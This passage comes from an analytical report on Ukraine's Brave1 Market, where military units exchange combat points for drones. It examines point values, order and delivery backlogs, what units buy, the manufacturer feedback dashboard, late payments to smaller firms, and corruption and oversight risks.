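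The site logs every step of an order, which offers some protection. A unit that decides not to buy must justify its decision, and both buyers and suppliers can face complaints. Specialists in defence procurement reform helped Brave1 design the process.

At launch, units could place custom orders only for FPV drones, including fibre-optic ones, and for interceptors shaped like small aeroplanes. Brave1 plans to add ground robots. Units cannot pay for custom orders with points, so a unit with an excellent combat record but no budget of its own cannot place one.

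### What points buy

Alcala, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives prices of 1.3 points for a basic FPV drone and 43 for a Vampire, a heavy six-rotor bomber. Capturing one soldier earns 120 points, enough for 92 FPV drones, or for two Vampires and 26 FPV drones. Destroying a tank earns 40 points, three fewer than a Vampire costs.

One unit exchanged about 25,000 points it earned in May 2025 for 600 Vampires, or just under 42 points each, which roughly matches the Vampire's price. It had earlier used points to get 1,000 drones for day and night operations, 100 Vampires and 40 reconnaissance drones.

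The value of a point in money is uncertain, because neither Brave1 nor the ministry appears to have published an official rate or a history of changes to it. The best evidence is a statement by the commander of the National Guard, who said in November 2026 that his units' 1.7 million points were equivalent to $195 million, Ukrinform reported. That works out at about $115 a point, though he did not explain the conversion. This rate can't reliably be used to convert the prices above, which date from 2025 or the very start of 2026, because the value of a point, the price of a drone or both may have changed since.

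At $115 a point, the 914,101 points that Brave1 awarded in May 2026 would be worth about $105 million, which gives an idea of what the programme costs. Units that save their points risk being able to buy fewer drones later, if the ministry lowers the value of a point or manufacturers raise their prices.

### Where orders stall

The ministry said in September 2026 that delivery takes 7 to 10 days on average, but this applies only to goods already in a warehouse. For anything else, the unit places a pre-order and waits while the manufacturer finds parts and builds the product, which can take much longer.

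The ministry's totals suggest that many orders are slow to arrive. By mid-September units had used points to order UAH 51.9 billion worth of equipment and had received almost UAH 40 billion worth, a gap of about UAH 12 billion. The total ordered had been about UAH 33 billion in June, so units ordered roughly UAH 6 billion worth a month over the summer, and the gap equals about two months of orders. If most orders arrived within 10 days, the gap would be closer to UAH 2 billion. Cancelled orders could account for part of the UAH 12 billion.

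Delays matter more for drones than for most equipment because conditions at the front change quickly. If Russian units start jamming a new frequency, a drone ordered two months ago may arrive with a radio that no longer works there. Manufacturers also change their designs, so the version a unit tested may no longer be on sale. A unit can solve some of these problems by buying a replacement part with points. It is unclear whether a unit can change a confirmed order, or whether it gets its points back if the manufacturer cannot deliver.

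A unit with no points or money can browse the catalogue but cannot order from it. New units and those whose work earns few points are most likely to be in this position. Such a unit may still have a balance to spend in DOT-Chain Defence's own catalogue if it belongs to that programme. Otherwise it depends on central supply or on a charity willing to buy what it has found.

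## What the marketplace has changed in procurement

Ukrainian officials usually report how much equipment units have ordered through Brave1 Market, and less often how much has arrived. Deliveries can come months after the orders.

### Orders and deliveries

The table gives running totals for equipment that units have ordered with points since August 2025. All the figures come from the Ministry of Defence or from Fedorov. UNN reported the earliest ones. The January totals are from the ministry's *Mykhailo Fedorov*, except the order value, which is from 112.ua's *Ukrainian Military Orders 240,000 Drones Worth UAH 13 Billion in Six Months*. The August totals are from the ministry's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*.

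| Date | Ordered with points | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 148,000 items worth UAH 8.5 billion | – |
| 29 January 2026 | 240,000 drones plus other equipment, worth UAH 13 billion in all | Over 160,000 items |
| June 2026 | Over 500,000 drones; over UAH 33 billion for all equipment | – |
| August 2026 | $1 billion | About 500,000 items |
| Mid-September 2026 | Over 750,000 items worth UAH 51.9 billion | Almost UAH 40 billion worth |

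Orders grew quickly in 2026, and deliveries grew too. Units ordered more than UAH 5 billion of equipment in June, a monthly record, according to *Troops order the largest volume of UAVs, UGVs and EW systems*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By spring, units had received 181,000 items since the start of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). That is more than they received in the new model's first six months.

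Hrytseniuk's July 2026 interview with РБК-Україна gives a figure of over UAH 35 billion for drones sold in a year. That figure probably includes more than drones, because it fits the June total, which also covers ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. The $1 billion reported in August looks rounded up, since it equals about UAH 45 billion at that month's exchange rate, UAH 10 billion more than the July figure.

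An August headline in Euromaidan Press put the marketplace's orders at $235 million but gave no time period or source. That is about UAH 10.5 billion, which falls between the totals for late 2025 and January 2026, so the outlet most likely repeated an old total months later.

The more than 590,000 drones that Ukrinform reported on 26 September were all ordered in 2026. Subtracting them from the 750,000 items ordered since August 2025 leaves about 160,000 for 2025, close to the 148,000 that Fedorov announced late that year. The comparison is rough because the 590,000 total covers only drones, while the 750,000 total covers all items.

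Unit funds barely affect these totals, since the purchaser's account had handled less than UAH 19 million when the ministry announced the account. But units had been finding products on the site and signing contracts elsewhere for more than a year before that. The site has no record of those purchases, so the catalogue's effect on how units spend their own money is unknown.

### The share of state purchases

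DOT-Chain Defence has larger totals than Brave1 Market. According to h.ua, units had received over 1.5 million items worth more than UAH 100 billion through DOT-Chain Defence by 11 November 2026. The headline of Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most* (2026) gives a similar value, over $2 billion, for items ordered rather than received.

These totals overlap with Brave1 Market's. Units had received almost UAH 40 billion worth of equipment in exchange for points by mid-September. If the agency's UAH 100 billion includes those deliveries, they make up about two-fifths of it or more. No breakdown seems to be public.

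The figure of one in five drones coming through DOT-Chain Defence covers only drones bought by the Defence Procurement Agency, not those that units buy themselves. The headline of Mukhina's earlier article, in October, nevertheless gave it as a share of the drones "that state buys". The figure is also a share of the number of drones, not of spending, so a cheap FPV drone counts as much as a long-range one that costs many times more.

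Points orders are a smaller part of supply when measured by money. The agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion in the first half of 2026, Delo.ua reported. In the same months, units used points to order equipment worth between UAH 20 billion and UAH 25 billion, or about 7% of the agency's total. The comparison is rough because units also use points to buy things other than drones, the agency's total may already include points contracts, and some of its contracts may cover deliveries well after June.

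Even a small share can matter to a unit. Fedorov said in the spring that equipment ordered with points came on top of standard supply and that about 95% of drone units used the system. If standard supply doesn't shrink in response, a unit that earns points gets more equipment as well as more choice. It is not clear whether the General Staff sends less to units that earn many points.

### Speed

The ministry's delivery times have shortened. In late 2025 Fedorov said units received goods within 10 to 20 days. ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* gives an average of 10 days for January 2026. In June the average was eight days for goods in stock, and figures published since then range from seven to ten days. For DOT-Chain Defence as a whole, h.ua gives an average of eight days for goods in stock and six weeks for pre-orders.

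The January average can't have covered every order, because about a third of the 240,000 drones had yet to arrive when Fedorov gave it. Units had been ordering about 40,000 a month, so the backlog equalled about two months of orders, as it did again in September. Deliveries from stock got faster between those dates, but the wait across all orders may not have become shorter.

Pre-orders don't fully explain September's gap of about UAH 12 billion either. Even if every order had been a pre-order that took six weeks, only about UAH 9 billion would have been outstanding at the summer's pace of ordering. Some orders probably take much longer than six weeks. Others may never arrive, or may have been delivered but still lack completed paperwork. Late payments to manufacturers could also have slowed production.

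Delivery times on the marketplace are hard to compare with those of central supply, though supporters of the system make the comparison. Delo.ua introduced its August report by saying that commanders no longer wait months for equipment. The seven days in that report cover shipping a product that the manufacturer has already built, under an agreement the agency has already signed, while the months it takes to fill a bulk contract can include setting specifications, negotiating, manufacturing and distributing the goods. The six-week wait for a pre-order is a fairer comparison, but there seems to be no public average for central contracts for the same models.

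Central contracts can stall before a factory starts work. In mid-August 2026 Ihor Fedirko, executive director of an association of arms manufacturers, warned that the ministry's switch to tenders was delaying new contracts and could leave the front short of weapons within months. РБК-Україна reported that the agency could not announce tenders because the General Staff had not approved the technical specifications. The association complained publicly later that month. By its account, 80–85% of the missing specifications appeared the next day, and officials then signed some of the delayed contracts.

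A unit ordering from the catalogue skips this stage because it chooses a product that already exists. The manufacturer also ships directly to the unit, not through a state warehouse. Both changes save time, but how many days they save on a given drone is unknown.

### What units buy

Ukrinform reported in September 2026 that units order more interceptors than any other type of drone on Brave1 Market, followed by one-way FPV drones with rotors. Interceptors destroy other drones in the air. Some models target reconnaissance drones, and others target Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

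Units spent the most money on bombers, large drones that drop munitions and return. Carrier drones, which transport smaller drones closer to their targets, were among the most expensive products.

Orders for one-way drones shaped like small aeroplanes grew fastest. At the peak, units were ordering six times as many as at the start of the year. The starting number may have been very low, however, and demand may have fallen since the peak.

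These figures are a better guide to what units lack than to what works at the front. A unit that gets plenty of ordinary FPV drones from central supply can save its points for interceptors, even if its crews fly far more FPV drones than interceptors.

The points rules also affect demand. The March 2026 decision to award points to mobile fire groups gave buying power to units with an obvious use for interceptors, which may partly explain why interceptors lead the orders. No comparable ranking from 2025 seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how much demand has shifted.

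Military units now have more products to choose from. Those spending points could choose from over 400 products in January 2026 and about 1,100 by August. DOT-Chain Defence's own catalogue had over 1,800 items from 300 Ukrainian manufacturers by November.

More choice also creates work for units. Two FPV drones that look alike may need different control stations, batteries or chargers. When one brigade relieves another, the new crews may not be able to fly the drones left behind. Every additional model needs pilots who have practised on it and technicians who can repair it.

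These problems are likely to be worst where units differ most in what they can buy. A unit with many points can buy a whole set of equipment and train on it, while a unit with few may end up with a handful of purchased interceptors and whatever central supply and charities send. Nobody seems to have published data on how often incompatible equipment sits unused, so this risk is unconfirmed.

### What manufacturers learn

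A bulk order tells a manufacturer how many drones the state wants, but little about what crews do with them. The dashboard that Brave1 opened in January 2026 fills some of that gap. According to ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback*, a manufacturer in the points programme can see:

- its share of points purchases, for each product and within its category
- how many hits its drones have made, how many points those hits earned and how the drones rank against similar models
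- which units use its products most actively and effectively
- what kinds of targets its drones hit and how far from the front line they operate

This information is useful to manufacturers. A company that sees its drones hitting targets only close to the front might work on their range. If its sales fall while its rivals' grow, it finds out within weeks and can ask the units that still fly its drones what went wrong.

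But the hit count is easy to misread, because a cheap drone that units buy in the tens of thousands will score more hits than an excellent one that few units have tried. A fair comparison would need hits per drone launched, which is not among the data ArmyInform lists. Manufacturers can't calculate this rate from the number of drones they have sold for points, because some of their hits come from drones that units received through central supply or charities.

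A drone's ranking also depends on the skill of the crews who fly it. If the best units all favour one model, it will rank highly even if an average crew would do better with another. The best test would compare two models flown by the same crews on the same part of the front.

These weaknesses matter more now that the General Staff chooses from a ranking based partly on combat results and marketplace orders. A product that gets an early lead on Brave1 Market can win central contracts, which supply it to more crews and so lead to more hits. This can waste money if the product led only because it was first, rather than because it was better.

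### Do small companies gain?

Units can now find small companies without a personal contact, and DOT-Chain Defence's catalogue lists 300 manufacturers. A few companies could still take most of the money. Each manufacturer can see its own share of sales on the dashboard, but no public table shows how sales are divided among companies.

Fast delivery favours companies with capital. A manufacturer can only ship within eight days if it has already paid for the parts and built the drones. A small company that builds to order will take longer, and a unit that needs drones this week will buy from someone else.

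Late payment adds to smaller manufacturers' disadvantage. Fedirko said in September 2026 that the state owed individual companies UAH 24 million or more for points orders. He said the largest manufacturers found a delayed payment of $1–2 million unpleasant but manageable, while some smaller ones were already having trouble paying their staff.

Fedirko blamed the new rule that parliament's national security committee must approve plans for military tax revenue, and pointed out that the law sets no deadline for the committee to respond. The Ministry of Defence receives 60% of that revenue, the State Service for Special Communications 30% and military units 10%. The units' share still reaches them automatically, so the rule delays money for points but not the money that units spend themselves.

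Fedirko represents manufacturers and has every reason to press the state for payment, but the ministry did not deny the delays.

### Prices and corruption risk

Neither Ukraine's Accounting Chamber, which audits public spending, nor the State Audit Service, the government's financial inspectorate, appears to have published findings about Brave1 Market. Anti-corruption groups and investigative reporters also don't seem to have documented inflated prices, poor quality or collusion on the site. This is weak evidence that the site is free of such problems, because outsiders can see few of the records they would need to check.

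The published totals give only limited evidence about prices. The average item ordered with points cost about UAH 57,000 up to late 2025 and about UAH 72,000 between then and mid-September 2026. Units may have bought more bombers and other costly models in the later period, so the increase doesn't show that the same drones became more expensive. To find out whether the marketplace lowers prices, an auditor would have to compare what the state pays for the same model through points orders, unit funds and central contracts.

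Fedorov has called Brave1 Market an anti-corruption project, arguing that ineffective products will not survive in transparent competition. The argument has some merit, because a unit that wastes its points on bad drones has to fight with them, so it has a stronger reason to choose well than an official in Kyiv does. Someone who wanted to rig sales would also have to influence many units instead of one office.

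A unit's buyer can still favour a friend's company or take a bribe, even if the unit suffers for it. The dashboard could make this slightly easier, because it shows manufacturers which units use their products most. A salesperson can use that list to ask for feedback or to choose whom to win over. Custom orders hide the unit's identity from manufacturers, but units cannot use points for them.

Price competition is also limited. The automatic auction applies only to custom orders for which offers match exactly. When ordering with points, units have some reason to choose cheaper drones, which leave them more points to spend. They have less reason to care whether the whole market is overpriced, because the agency pays in hryvnias.

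Parliament's new role won't enable it to catch inflated prices. The committee said in a public statement, reported by РБК-Україна, that it has no say over individual contracts or payments. Even the ministry's letter asking for approval was marked for official use only.

Units have some control over quality because the final payment depends on their signature when the goods arrive. Advance payments of up to 70% weaken that control, since the manufacturer already has most of the money. No figures on defective or returned drones seem to be public.

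The European Union may ask for stricter checks if its loans refinance the points programme. In October 2026, according to h.ua, Ukraine and the EU discussed oversight of the EU's Ukraine Support Loan and reforms to defence procurement. It is unclear whether that loan will pay for points orders.
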